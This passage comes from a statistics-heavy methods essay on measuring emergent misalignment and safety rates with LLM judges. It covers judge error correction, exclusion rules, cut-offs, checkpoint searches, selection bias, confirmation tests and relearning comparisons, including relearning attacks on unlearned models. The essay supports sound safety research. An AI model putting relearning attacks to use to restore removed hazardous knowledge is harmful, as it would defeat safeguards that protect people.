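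Here $N$ is the number of completions the judge labels, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of aligned and misaligned answers in the human-labelled set. Only the first term shrinks as $N$ grows.

If ShieldGemma labels 14% of 1,000 completions unsafe, and its error rates were estimated from 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, the corrected unsafe rate is 10%, with a standard error of 10.1 points. With unlimited completions, the standard error would still be 9.7 points. Using only human labels on 100 of the model's own responses would reduce it to 3 points.

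Lee and colleagues examined this trade-off on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. Even with unlimited responses to label, none of seven judges gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, one judge did. In simulations with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and 200 human labels, however, Lee and colleagues' corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates.

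For matching, the experimenter must also decide whether to estimate the judge's errors once or separately for each model. Applying the same correction to both models cannot reveal a false match, because equal measured rates stay equal. The correction only divides the measured gap by $Y$, which also magnifies any part of the gap caused by differences in judge error.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers, and the judge Mistral Large marked them. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

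| Estimate | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| One correction for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Human labels for each model (PPI++) | −0.9 | +14.9 |

The math result is more worrying for matching because the two models were almost perfectly matched. The judge's Youden index was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. A check for unequal judge quality would not have flagged a problem, yet the shared correction produced a difference of nearly nine points with high confidence. In biology, where the indices were 0.09 and 0.38, the correction ranked the wrong model higher, again with high confidence.

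PPI++, the method in the last row, starts with the human-labelled rate for a sample of one model's answers. It then adjusts that rate using the difference between the judge's rates on the full set and on the sample. It gives the judge's labels little weight when the judge is poor. Fiedler found PPI++ the most reliable option, but its interval for math still ran from −8.4 to +5.9 points, and its interval for biology missed the true difference.

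### Which answers count

An exclusion rule can change the measured rate without any change in the number of misaligned answers. Betley's group asks a judge to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and counts an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The coherence condition prevents nonsense from counting as misalignment.

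Wang and colleagues resample four kinds of invalid answer: off-topic, garbled, refusing, and satirical or absurd. They adopted this rule because many answers flagged as misaligned in early experiments fitted one of these categories better. For a single prompt, resampling gives the same expected misalignment rate as dropping the invalid answers, because both measure the share of misaligned answers among valid ones.

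That share can differ from the share among all answers. Here are three hypothetical models with 1,000 answers each:

| Model | Misaligned | Aligned | Invalid | Rate among all answers | Rate among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 950 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Checkpoint A | 30 | 570 | 400 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Checkpoint B | 50 | 700 | 250 | 5.0% | 6.7% |

Checkpoint A matches the base model only if the experimenter excludes invalid answers, and checkpoint B matches it only if they are kept. Under Wang and colleagues' 15% limit on invalid answers, this effect would be small, because excluding them would raise a 5% rate to at most 5.9%.

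Whether a refusal should count depends on the behaviour being measured. Domingues and colleagues keep refusals in the total for four behaviours, including dangerous content and toxic language, because declining is the aligned response. They exclude refusals for the other four, including hallucination and sycophancy, because a refusal leaves no answer to compare with the reference. By the same logic, a safety rate should include refusals. Garbled text is more of a problem for a safety rate, because it violates no policy, so a model broken by training could appear safe.

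### Moving the cut-off

A match can also depend on the cut-off the experimenter chooses between aligned and misaligned. Domingues and colleagues recompute their results with alignment cut-offs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and coherence cut-offs of 30, 50 and 70. For each of the 15 combinations, they calculate how closely the ranking of models agrees with the ranking under the usual cut-offs. This check is sensible for a benchmark, but matching needs a stricter one, because two models can keep their places in a ranking while the gap between their rates grows from zero to five points.

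The position of the cut-off matters more when a judge uses only a few of the available scores. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used the scoring method of Betley's group, but with a compressed version of Qwen2.5-72B as the judge instead of GPT-4o. In a calibration check, this judge's alignment scores fell on only about ten values, so the share of answers scored below 30 depended mostly on how often the judge gave one particular score. Suppose a judge gives 2% of answers a score of 20 or less and another 6% a score of exactly 30. The misalignment rate is 2% if the rule is "below 30" and 8% if it is "30 or below".

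Nadaf also compares each result only with its own control, not with rates from other question sets or judge runs. The choice of questions alone can change the rate a great deal. The insecure-code model from Betley's group had a misalignment rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. An experimenter should likewise have the same judge score the baseline and the checkpoint on the same questions, rather than take the baseline score from a published table.

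### Checks before matching

The most useful check is to label some answers from each model by hand, without knowing which model wrote them. With one answer to each of 44 prompts, the experimenter can label them all and doesn't need the judge. For larger evaluations, the experimenter should label a random sample that includes answers the judge did not flag. Wang and colleagues read a sample of high-scoring answers from every model they call misaligned and confirm that most of those answers are misaligned. That catches false alarms but not misses, which were ShieldGemma's main fault.

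If the judge wrongly flags about 4% of aligned answers, estimating the difference between two models' false-alarm rates to within 3 percentage points takes about 330 aligned answers from each model. If the difference is large, estimating each model's rate from its own human labels is better than applying a shared correction.

The experimenter should then compare how many of each model's answers were refusals, incoherent or off-topic, and calculate the gap between the models' scores with and without those answers. If the scores match only when those answers are included, or only when they are excluded, the experimenter can look for another checkpoint or explain why that choice suits the question.

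The experimenter should also repeat the match at other cut-offs, which requires no new completions. For the 1-to-5 grades, this means counting grades of 3 and above, and then only grades of 5. ShieldGemma's Yes or No can be converted into a probability, so the cut-off for the safety rate can be moved too. A second judge from a different model family is a further test. Domingues and colleagues use Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, and calculate the change from the base model separately for each before averaging, because the two judges may use the scale differently. For a match, the separate results are more informative than the average, since a gap of +4 points from one judge and −4 from the other would average to zero.

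## How to search a training run for the matching checkpoint

A Stage 2 run can contain hundreds of checkpoints, too many to measure precisely. The experimenter first measures a coarse grid of checkpoints, narrows the search to a window, measures more finely there, chooses a candidate and confirms it on new completions. Every measurement contains chance error, and the rule for choosing the candidate determines how much of that error ends up in the starting point of Stage 3.

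### From a coarse grid to a window

Evaluating checkpoints at wide intervals shows roughly where the score returns to the baseline. Huang and colleagues evaluate Stage 2 every 128 steps, then every step in the interval where the score approaches the baseline. The first evaluations have to be close enough together that the score is unlikely to dip below the baseline and recover between two of them.

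A good window has one end where the score is clearly still on the trained side of the baseline (the side to which Stage 1 moved it) and another where it has clearly passed the baseline. A clear difference could be two standard errors of the gap between the score and the baseline, which is 4.5 percentage points for a safety rate near 50% on 1,000 prompts and about nine points for a misalignment rate near 5% on 44 prompts. No rate can be nine points below 5%, so a single reading on 44 prompts can't establish the far end of the window. The experimenter has to sample more completions there, or extend the window until several readings in a row are at or below the baseline.

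Measuring every step within the window is rarely worthwhile. Suppose the safety rate falls by 6.4 points over 128 steps, or 0.05 points per step. Measuring all 128 checkpoints on 1,000 completions each takes 128,000 completions and gives each reading a standard error of 1.6 points. Measuring only eight checkpoints, spaced 16 steps apart, on 16,000 completions each takes the same total and reduces the standard error to 0.4 points. Neighbouring checkpoints would differ by 0.8 points, so one of the eight should be within about 0.4 points of the baseline.

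Storage can also limit how many checkpoints the experimenter keeps. A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 128 copies take about 2 terabytes. The experimenter can instead save the model and the optimiser's state only at the coarse points, then rerun training over the window with the same data in the same order to get the finer checkpoints.

Stage 2 should continue well past the apparent crossing. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of validation criteria, distinguishes between choosing a checkpoint after a run is complete and using the same score to decide when to end training. If training ends at the first good reading, there are no later readings that could show it was a fluke.

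### Three rules on the same readings

Here are five invented readings from a Stage 2 window, each based on 44 prompts with one answer per prompt. The baseline reading is 2 of 44.

| Stage 2 step | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 9 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Monotone fit | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The nearest-score rule selects the checkpoint whose measured score is closest to the baseline score, which is step 30. The first-crossing rule selects the earliest checkpoint at or below the baseline score, which is also step 30. A search using this rule would end without measuring steps 40 and 50.

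The fitted-curve rule uses all the readings. If the true rate only falls during this part of Stage 2, the rise from 2 to 4 must be due to chance. A monotone fit replaces the two readings with their average, 3. The line between step 40 and step 50 then passes through 2 at step 45, so the crossing comes 15 steps later than under the other rules.

Huang and colleagues' rule combines the first two, accepting either the checkpoint with the smallest gap or one that has already passed the baseline. These can be different checkpoints, so a protocol should state which has priority and how to break ties, which are common with 44 prompts. If the true rate falls from 20% to 0% by one point per checkpoint, an average of 2.2 checkpoints will score exactly 2 of 44. Always taking the earliest would favour checkpoints on the trained side. Choosing at random avoids that preference, but the tied checkpoints'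 true rates still average 6.5%, above the measured 4.5%.

### Why the best-looking match is partly luck

Suppose Stage 2 has levelled off at a true misalignment rate of 10%, and the baseline reading is 2 of 44. With a tolerance of 0.03, a checkpoint passes if it gives one, two or three misaligned answers. The table shows how often that happens when each completion is an independent draw with the same risk:

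| True misalignment rate | One checkpoint passes | At least one of five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 34% | 87% |
| 15% | 9% | 36% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 7% |

If the experimenter tries five checkpoints with a true rate of 10%, the chance that all five fail to match is $0.66^5$, or 13%, so the search finds a false match 87% of the time. In 45% of such searches, at least one checkpoint matches the baseline reading exactly.

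These results depend somewhat on the assumption that every prompt carries equal risk. If eight prompts produce a misaligned answer 55% of the time and the others never do, the overall rate is still 10% but the count varies less. A single checkpoint then passes 26% of the time, and at least one of five passes 78% of the time.

On average, the 10% checkpoints that pass give 2.4 misaligned answers in the search. On a fresh set of completions they give 4.4, because their low counts in the search were due to chance. This is regression to the mean. An extreme reading usually combines a real difference with a chance error, and only the real difference is likely to recur. Francis Galton described the effect in the nineteenth century after finding that the children of tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents, as *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*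 recounts.

A larger sample makes false matches rarer, but searching more checkpoints makes them more likely. Suppose a run has levelled off at a safety rate of 54% and the baseline reading is 50%. If each checkpoint is scored on 1,000 freshly drawn prompts, it has only a 1% chance of passing the 0.005 tolerance, but there is a 72% chance that at least one of 128 checkpoints passes. The ordinary 95% interval around a passing checkpoint's reading runs from about 47% to 53%, which excludes the true rate of 54%.

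Statisticians call the general problem the winner's curse. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, explains it for candidates whose readings have normally distributed errors. The candidate with the highest reading probably had a favourable error, so its reading is biased and the usual confidence interval no longer has its stated coverage. A search for a match favours errors, positive or negative, that push a reading towards the baseline, so the measured gap understates the true one.

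Measurement noise also limits how closely the nearest-score rule can match the baseline. If the true score moves steadily through the baseline in very small steps, evaluating more checkpoints shrinks the smallest measured gap toward zero, but the chosen checkpoint's true gap still has a standard deviation of about one standard error of a single reading. For a safety rate near 50% on 1,000 prompts, that is 1.6 percentage points, whether the search covers 50 checkpoints or 500.

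#### Matching runs that differ

Regression to the mean does more harm when the runs being compared tend towards different levels. *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (2022) examines studies that match treated and untreated groups on an earlier outcome. If the groups would have changed in parallel without treatment, matching on a noisy outcome creates a bias proportional to $1-r$, where $r$ is the reliability, the share of the variation in readings that reflects true differences.

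The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints. Suppose candidate checkpoints have true safety rates averaging 54% in a run with a long Stage 1 and 50% in a run with a short one. Within each run, the true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each reading has a standard error of 1.6 points. The reliability is then $2^2/(2^2+1.6^2)$, or about 0.61. If the experimenter picks a checkpoint from each run with the same reading, the one from the run with the long Stage 1 will still have a true rate that is higher on average by $4 \times (1-0.61)$, or about 1.6 points.

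#### Evidence from choosing the best checkpoint

Most evidence on selection luck comes from searches for the best checkpoint. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a team that selected checkpoints on 36 questions. When the team retested its best checkpoints on 500 samples, their scores fell by 7 to 11 points. The differences between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise. The same version of the training method was still best on the larger test.

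Chang and colleagues measured the effect across their 75 fine-tuning runs. They split each test set in half at random, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this for 200 splits per run, using each half in turn to choose the checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 percentage points on the half used for choosing, and by 0.05 points on the other half, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34. They call the difference of 1.29 points same-item optimism. Even the task with the smallest test set had 250 questions in each half, and the largest had 2,000. Each run had 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints.

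Using a larger validation set to choose the checkpoint helped modestly. In 60 of the runs, all trained on mathematics, increasing the set from 32 examples to between 305 and 313 raised the selected checkpoint's accuracy on separate test questions by 0.32 points. In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, increasing it from 32 to 1,024 examples raised accuracy by 0.87 points.

These experiments tested how to choose the best checkpoint rather than one that matches a baseline, so their numbers don't predict the error in a match. But the split-half method is easy to apply to matching. With 20 completions for each of 44 prompts, the experimenter can use ten per prompt to choose a checkpoint and the other ten to measure its gap from the baseline. Repeating this over many random splits shows how much the search understates the gap in that run.

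### First crossing and the head start

The first-crossing rule also tends to stop the search too early. During Stage 2 the true score approaches the baseline from the trained side. Measurement noise can push a reading past the baseline before the true score gets there, which ends the search, while noise in the other direction only prolongs it. The risk of stopping early therefore grows with each checkpoint measured before the true crossing.

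The size of the bias depends on how many readings the experimenter takes while the score is near the baseline. Here is the average true score at which the search stops, if it begins well on the trained side and the score falls steadily:

| Score | Baseline reading | Fall per checkpoint | Average true score at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rate, 1,000 prompts | 50% | 0.2 points | 51.7% |
| Safety rate, 1,000 prompts | 50% | 1 point | 50.2% |
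| Misalignment rate, 44 prompts | 4.5% | 1 point | 9.5% |
| Misalignment rate, 44 prompts | 4.5% | 5 points | 4.7% |

In 91% of cases, the search of the slow misalignment run, which starts at 20%, ends before the true rate has fallen to 5%. The fast run has few checkpoints at which the search could stop early, and if the true rate is still just above 5% at one checkpoint, it is well below 5% at the next. The errors from stopping early and from overshooting therefore nearly cancel in the fast run.

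Medical trials have a similar problem when investigators stop them early because a treatment looks effective. In *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, Liu and Garrison (2022) simulated a million trials of a typical size, each with one early look at the data. Among trials that crossed the threshold for stopping, the true reduction in risk was roughly two thirds of the observed reduction. The number of events, such as heart attacks or strokes, mattered most. Trials that stopped with a median of 72 events overstated the reduction by a median of 15 percentage points, compared with 2 points for larger trials with a median of 588 events. By that measure, a reading of 2 of 44 is extremely weak evidence, because it rests on two events.

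#### When the bias could look like an effect of Stage 1

If the score passes the baseline at the same speed in every run, and the experimenter measures every run in the same way, first crossing makes all the runs appear to reach the baseline too early by the same amount on average. Like a shared error in the baseline, this would distort the comparison of Stage 3 with Stage 1, but not the comparison between long and short Stage 1 runs.

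The bias could look like an effect of Stage 1 length if a longer Stage 1 made the score pass the baseline more slowly in Stage 2. In the safety example, runs that fall by 0.2 points per checkpoint start Stage 3 about 1.5 points higher than runs that fall by 1 point, so they need three fewer steps at a learning speed of 0.5 points per step. That could explain all of a three-step difference between runs, but only a small part of a 30-step difference. In the misalignment example, the starting gap is almost five points, which is larger than the baseline rate.

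If a longer Stage 1 made the score pass the baseline faster, the bias would work against the expected result, so a finding that Stage 3 was still quicker would be more convincing. Huang and colleagues observed that the score returned to the baseline rapidly however long Stage 1 was, which makes large differences in speed less likely. However, the relevant speed is the one near the baseline, not over the whole of Stage 2. An experimenter can estimate it from the readings on either side of the crossing and compare it between runs.

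First crossing can work well with precise measurements. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes AlgoPerf, a benchmark that compares training algorithms by how long a model takes to first reach its targets. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports newer results using the same measure. The 2023 rules have two safeguards that a matching experiment could borrow. A model has to reach a target on both validation and test data, so luck on one set is not enough. The designers also set each validation target by running the best configuration 20 times with different seeds and taking the median result, which keeps a single lucky run from setting the target.

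In the misalignment example, requiring two independent samples to cross would make early stops much rarer. A checkpoint with a true rate of 10% scores 2 of 44 or lower 17% of the time on one sample, but only 3% of the time on both. However, a checkpoint with a true rate of 5% passes both only 39% of the time, so the search would often continue past it.

### Fitting a curve through the crossing

Fitting a curve reduces the effect of chance error in any one reading by combining it with neighbouring readings. If the score follows a straight line through the window, the fitted value at the centre of $k$ equally precise readings has a standard error $\sqrt{k}$ times smaller than that of one reading. Twenty readings on 1,000 prompts each would reduce the standard error from 1.6 points to 0.35. With the same 20 readings, the nearest-score rule could still leave a typical error of about 1.6 points.

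Assuming that the score follows a straight line is often reasonable over a short window, but it is a strong assumption for a whole run. Isotonic regression assumes only that the true score never reverses direction. Its standard algorithm goes through the readings in order, and when an adjacent pair violates the expected direction, it replaces both readings with their average, weighted by sample size. If the next reading conflicts with that average, the algorithm adds it to the group, and it continues this way until no violations remain.

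The result has flat stretches wherever the algorithm has averaged readings. If a flat stretch lies exactly at the baseline, the crossing has no single location. Oron and Flournoy (2017), in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, solve this for medical studies that look for the dose producing a given response rate. They place each average at a single point, the weighted centre of the doses that went into it, and draw straight lines between the points. In the earlier example, the average of 3 moves to step 35. The line from there to the reading of 1 at step 50 passes through 2 at step 42.5 instead of 45. (The method expects a rising curve, so for a falling misalignment rate the experimenter would count aligned answers.)

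Oron and Flournoy tested both methods on simulated studies with five doses and yes/no responses. With 80 responses and smooth curves, centring reduced the typical error in the estimated dose by 17% to 29%. On staircase-shaped curves, it slightly improved the estimate for one target and worsened it for the other. A Stage 2 score that holds steady and then drops suddenly would produce a similar curve.

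#### An interval for the crossing step

One simple way to put an interval around the crossing is to draw a confidence band around the curve and take every step at which the band contains the baseline. Another is to divide the width of the score's interval by the slope of the curve. The centred fit above falls by two answers over 15 steps, or 0.30 points per step. The 95% Wilson interval for 2 of 44 is 13.8 points wide, which corresponds to about 46 steps. That is longer than the 40-step window, so these readings show that the rate fell but give almost no information about where it crossed the baseline.

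In Oron and Flournoy's simulations, 90% intervals based on the slope contained the true dose 92% to 95% of the time for smooth curves, but only 74% to 84% of the time for staircase curves. Intervals from the band were wider, and in small studies they often did not exist because the band never crossed the target on both sides. Coverage also fell when earlier responses determined which doses to test next, as happens when results from a coarse grid determine where to measure finely. In that case, coverage for smooth curves was 80% with 20 responses and about 92% with 80 responses.

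Error in the baseline score also widens the interval. An experimenter should repeat the calculation at both ends of the baseline's confidence interval before giving much weight to the exact step.

Smoothing methods designed for other purposes can shift the estimated crossing. Heineman and colleagues used an exponential moving average, which gives most weight to recent checkpoints, to predict which of two models would be better at the end of training. It predicted this more accurately than single readings at almost every point in training. But this kind of average lags behind a falling score, so it would place the crossing too late and start Stage 3 from a checkpoint already below the baseline. A fit used to locate the crossing should include readings from both sides of it.

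A checkpoint chosen from a fitted curve can also have a measured score outside the tolerance. In the example, the curve's best match is at step 42 or 43, but the nearest measured checkpoint, step 40, scored 4 of 44. It is better to measure a checkpoint near step 42 properly than to return to step 30, since a single checkpoint can truly differ from the trend.

### Searching by halves

If Stage 2 moves the score in only one direction, the experimenter can search the window by bisection. They measure the middle checkpoint, keep the half that should contain the point where the score crosses the baseline, and repeat. Searching 128 checkpoints this way takes seven measurements. At 1,000 completions per measurement, that is 7,000 completions, compared with 128,000 for measuring every checkpoint.

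If a checkpoint's measured score falls on the wrong side of the baseline, the search continues in the wrong half, but this is likely only when the true score is close to the baseline. If the baseline is 50%, a checkpoint with a true safety rate of 55% has a less than 0.1% chance of scoring below it on 1,000 prompts. The risk is greater with 44 prompts, where a checkpoint with a true misalignment rate of 15% has a 3% chance of scoring 2 of 44 or lower.

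Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study this problem as a row of $n$ coins, sorted by their unknown chance of landing heads. The task is to find where that chance crosses a target to within $\varepsilon$. Each coin corresponds to a checkpoint and each flip to a completion. For a target $S_0$ and a large number of coins, their method needs about

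$$\frac{2S_0(1-S_0)}{\varepsilon^2}\ln n$$

flips. It begins by treating every location as equally likely, flips the coin that would be most informative, updates the probabilities and repeats. Ordinary bisection with repeated flips needs an extra factor that grows very slowly with $n$.

For 128 checkpoints, a baseline of 50% and an error of 3 points, the formula gives about 2,700 completions. This is only the leading term, so a real search would need more. In Gretta and Price's experiments, which used coins in place of checkpoints and an error of 10 points, their method beat ordinary bisection with about 1,000 coins or more. Their method also switches coins after every flip, which would mean loading another checkpoint for every completion. For a window of 128 checkpoints, ordinary bisection with a large batch at each stop is more practical. It gives fewer readings for fitting a curve but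 leaves most of the budget for confirmation.

### Confirming the candidate

Under any search rule, a checkpoint may be selected because its score matched the baseline by chance. Choosing the checkpoint on one sample and confirming the match on another guards against this. If the match only has to hold on the 44 probing prompts, the confirmation sample consists of new completions to the same prompts. If the safety rate is meant to describe harmful requests in general, the confirmation sample should also use new prompts.

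The baseline needs new completions too. Suppose the base model's true misalignment rate is 8%, but its first reading was 2 of 44, or about 4.5%. A checkpoint with a true rate of 4.5% would then appear to match, even on fresh completions, if it were compared with that old reading. One large new baseline sample can serve every run, but any error in it will affect all the comparisons.

With 21 completions per prompt, each model gives 924 answers. If 60 of the candidate's answers and 50 of the base model's are misaligned, the confirmed gap is 1.1 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.7 to 2.9. This interval is just inside an equivalence margin of 3 points. A false match with a true rate of 10%, compared with a base model at 5%, would pass this test less than once in a thousand attempts. The report should give the confirmed gap and its interval. It can also give the gap from the search,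 but only to describe how the candidate was found.

The experimenter should decide before the search what to do if a candidate fails confirmation. Resampling the same candidate until it passes has the same flaw as choosing the first checkpoint whose score crosses the baseline. It is better to use the failed sample to choose the next candidate. For example, if the score is still 2 points above the baseline and falls by 0.1 points per step, the next candidate should come from about 20 steps later and have its own confirmation sample.

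Each further attempt is another chance to accept a bad match. A checkpoint exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but if three such checkpoints are tested, the chance that at least one passes is 14%. If the protocol allows three attempts, giving each test a 1.7% chance of a false pass (5% divided by three) keeps the total risk below 5%. The acceptance rule then uses 2.13 standard errors instead of 1.645. With 900 completions per model, a misalignment rate of 5% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this lowers the largest acceptable difference from 11 misaligned answers to 7.

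Some runs may never yield a confirmed match. Dropping them without saying so could bias the comparison, particularly if runs with a long Stage 1 are harder to match. The protocol could instead exclude the seed at every Stage 1 length, or keep the run and report it separately as unmatched. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a reporting guideline for medical trials, recommends giving the reason when a trial ends early. The equivalent for a checkpoint search is to report the selection rule, the number of checkpoints measured and every failed confirmation.

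## What can be concluded from runs that start at a matched score

Even after a confirmed match, the true scores of two runs differ a little. If the score moves by $r$ per step near the start of Stage 3, a starting gap of $g$ gives one run a head start of about $g/r$ steps. If this head start is much smaller than the measured difference in relearning time, it cannot be the main explanation for that difference.

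### What a leftover gap is worth in steps

Huang and colleagues present their Stage 3 results as curves and do not state speeds, so the speeds in these examples are invented.

Suppose again that model A needs 60 steps to go from a safety rate of 45% to 90%, and model B needs 90. Both scored exactly 45% at the start, each on 1,000 prompts. The estimated difference between their true starting rates still has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so A could plausibly have started 4.4 points ahead. If both models learn at B's average speed of 0.5 points per step, that lead would save A about nine steps and so would explain less than a third of the 30-step difference.

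Suppose a model with a short Stage 1 takes 20 steps to go from a 5% misalignment rate to 50%, and a model with a long Stage 1 takes 14. With 44 answers per model, a true lead of 5 points is only about one standard error, so the second model could start with that lead and still score 5%. At the first model's average of 2.25 points per step, the lead would explain about two of the six steps between them.

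But a rate near zero probably rises slowly at first. If the speed were proportional to $S(1-S)$, the score's log-odds would rise by the same amount at every step, and the score would follow an S-shaped curve. On that curve, the slower model takes five of its 20 steps to go from 5% to 10%, so a lead of 5 points would account for five of the six steps. For the safety rate, the curve is steepest near 50%, and the lead saves seven steps instead of nine. Real curves may have other shapes, so the experimenter should measure $r$ over the range that the gap covers.

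On the S-shaped curve, a starting gap also widens even when both models learn by the same rule. After ten steps, a model that began at 5% is at 19% and one that began at 10% is at 33%, so the gap has grown from 5 points to 14. The two curves would stay parallel on a log-odds scale, so replotting Stage 3 on that scale is an easy way to check for this effect.

A matched score is least informative when it is near zero. Models with true misalignment rates of 0.1% and 1% will both usually give no misaligned answers out of 44, but on the same curve, the model at 0.1% needs about 16 more steps to reach 1%.

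### Adjusting for a gap that remains

Zhou could not reach an exact match and corrected for the remaining gap. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 576 invented facts, such as "the element of Myrorak is zoridium." Zhou set thresholds on 384 facts and kept the other 192 for the final comparison.

In each run, a fact had one of three training histories. In the learned history, the model trained on the fact. In the control history, it trained on the name and the answer equally often but never together. In the wrong history, it learned a false answer to the same question. The main comparison used the learned and control histories, and a second set of runs added the wrong history. Zhou rotated the facts through the histories from run to run, so no history had easier facts.

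Zhou then trained every model on about 3,000 new facts, which weakened their recall of the old ones. The lead of the learned facts over the control facts shrank and later partly recovered, even though the old facts were not repeated. On a coarse grid of checkpoints, the smallest lead appeared to be 1.1 to 1.5 nats, at step 250. (Nats measure log-odds with natural logarithms, so a lead of one nat means odds 2.7 times as high.) On a finer grid, the lead fell to 0.38 to 0.43 nats between steps 75 and 125. Bisection could also miss a low point like this.

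Zhou rejected the recipe that cut the lead to about 0.09 nats because it broke the model, raising its perplexity to about 1,900. The model was then as uncertain about each piece of text as if it were choosing among 1,900 equally likely options. Zhou ran the main test from step 100 instead.

For each fact, Zhou retrained a copy of the step-100 model on two statements of that fact and measured the gain in log-odds after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. The savings are the average gain for learned facts minus the average gain for control facts:

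| Seed | Savings (nats) | 95% interval | Savings at equal starting levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.075 to 0.249 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.209 | 0.061 to 0.350 | 0.264 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.048 to 0.266 | 0.248 |
| Mean | 0.177 | | 0.245 |

For the last column, Zhou fitted a smooth curve of gain against starting level for each history and compared the curves at equal starting levels. Zhou also regressed each fact's savings on its remaining lead. The intercept, which estimates the savings at a lead of zero, was positive for all three seeds (0.228 for one) and larger than the raw savings for two. If the lead had caused the savings, both corrections should have reduced them.

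Zhou measured the remaining lead and the gain with differently worded questions. If both had used the same questions, a starting reading that was too low by chance would have made the lead look small and the gain look large, distorting the regression. For the same reason, an experimenter who matches checkpoints should not reuse the search reading as the first point of the Stage 3 curve.

Neither correction is conclusive, because both depend on overlapping starting levels and cover only the behaviour that Zhou measured.

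The wrong history tests a different explanation, that practice with a question makes any answer to it easier to learn. Wrong facts had no advantage over control facts (−0.002 nats on average), but learned facts had an advantage of 0.171 nats over wrong ones. The false answer may have slowed relearning, so 0.171 nats is an upper bound on the benefit of having learned the correct answer.

The effect was small in practical terms. Earlier learning saved about 0.7 of an update, or 18% of the roughly four updates that a completely new fact needed. For one seed, the interval for this saving included zero. Zhou tested one model with three seeds, and the intervals cover variation between facts within each trained model but not variation between training runs.

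Zhou's results at other checkpoints show the risk of relying on subtraction alone. From step 50 to step 250, the savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats. At step 0, before any erosion, they were −4.89 nats, because the model could already recall the learned facts and had little room to improve.

An experimenter who can't match safety rates closely could make a similar correction. This means starting Stage 3 from several neighbouring Stage 2 checkpoints in every run and fitting

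$$T = a + b\,(S - S_0) + c\,\log_2 L,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps to the target and $L$ is the length of Stage 1. The coefficient $c$ estimates how much each doubling of Stage 1 changes the relearning time of models with the same starting score. Errors in the measured $S$ weaken the correction. If the true starting scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and each reading has a standard error of 1.6 points, the estimate of $b$ comes out about a fifth too small, and about a fifth of the head start remains. Checkpoints from one run also share a history, so 60 Stage 3 runs that branch from 12 Stage 2 runs provide only 12 independent histories.

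### Comparisons at matched accuracy

Unlearning methods differ in how much knowledge they remove, which makes it hard to compare how much returns after retraining. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested an existing method with and without an addition of their own. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning left accuracies of 20.2% without the addition and 25.9% with it. Retraining then raised them by 17.0 and 5.7 points. Because the starting accuracies differed, Xiao and colleagues also retrained from checkpoints saved throughout unlearning and compared pairs with nearly equal accuracy:

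| Subject | Method | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Existing | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity | With addition | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | Existing | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology | With addition | 22.8% | 25.4% |

For cybersecurity, matching reduced the addition's advantage in accuracy gain from 11.3 points to 6.6. Its advantage in final accuracy hardly changed (5.6 points before matching and 6.3 after). So unequal starting scores caused part of the original difference in gain, but the addition still helped. The matched models also had nearly equal losses on ordinary text, so general damage to one of them is unlikely to explain the difference.

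The evidence is limited, however. Xiao and colleagues held out only about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, and they report one matched pair per subject, without uncertainty intervals. They retrained from every saved checkpoint, so they could have used much more of their data by plotting final accuracy against starting accuracy.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, studied image classifiers that had unlearned one of ten classes. The models in this table all started with an accuracy of about 0% on that class. Yong and colleagues retrained them on five images of it and counted the epochs (passes through those images) until accuracy on the class reached 90%:

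| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | Not reached | – |

SCRUB recovered fastest, but by then it got every image from the other classes wrong. A comparison of relearning speeds therefore needs a check that the models still work both before and after retraining. The ranges also omit runs that never recovered, and averaging only the successful runs can make a model that usually fails look fast. Zhou avoided this with a Kaplan–Meier estimate, a method from medical statistics that keeps unfinished cases in the calculation.

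### Why equal scores do not mean equal models

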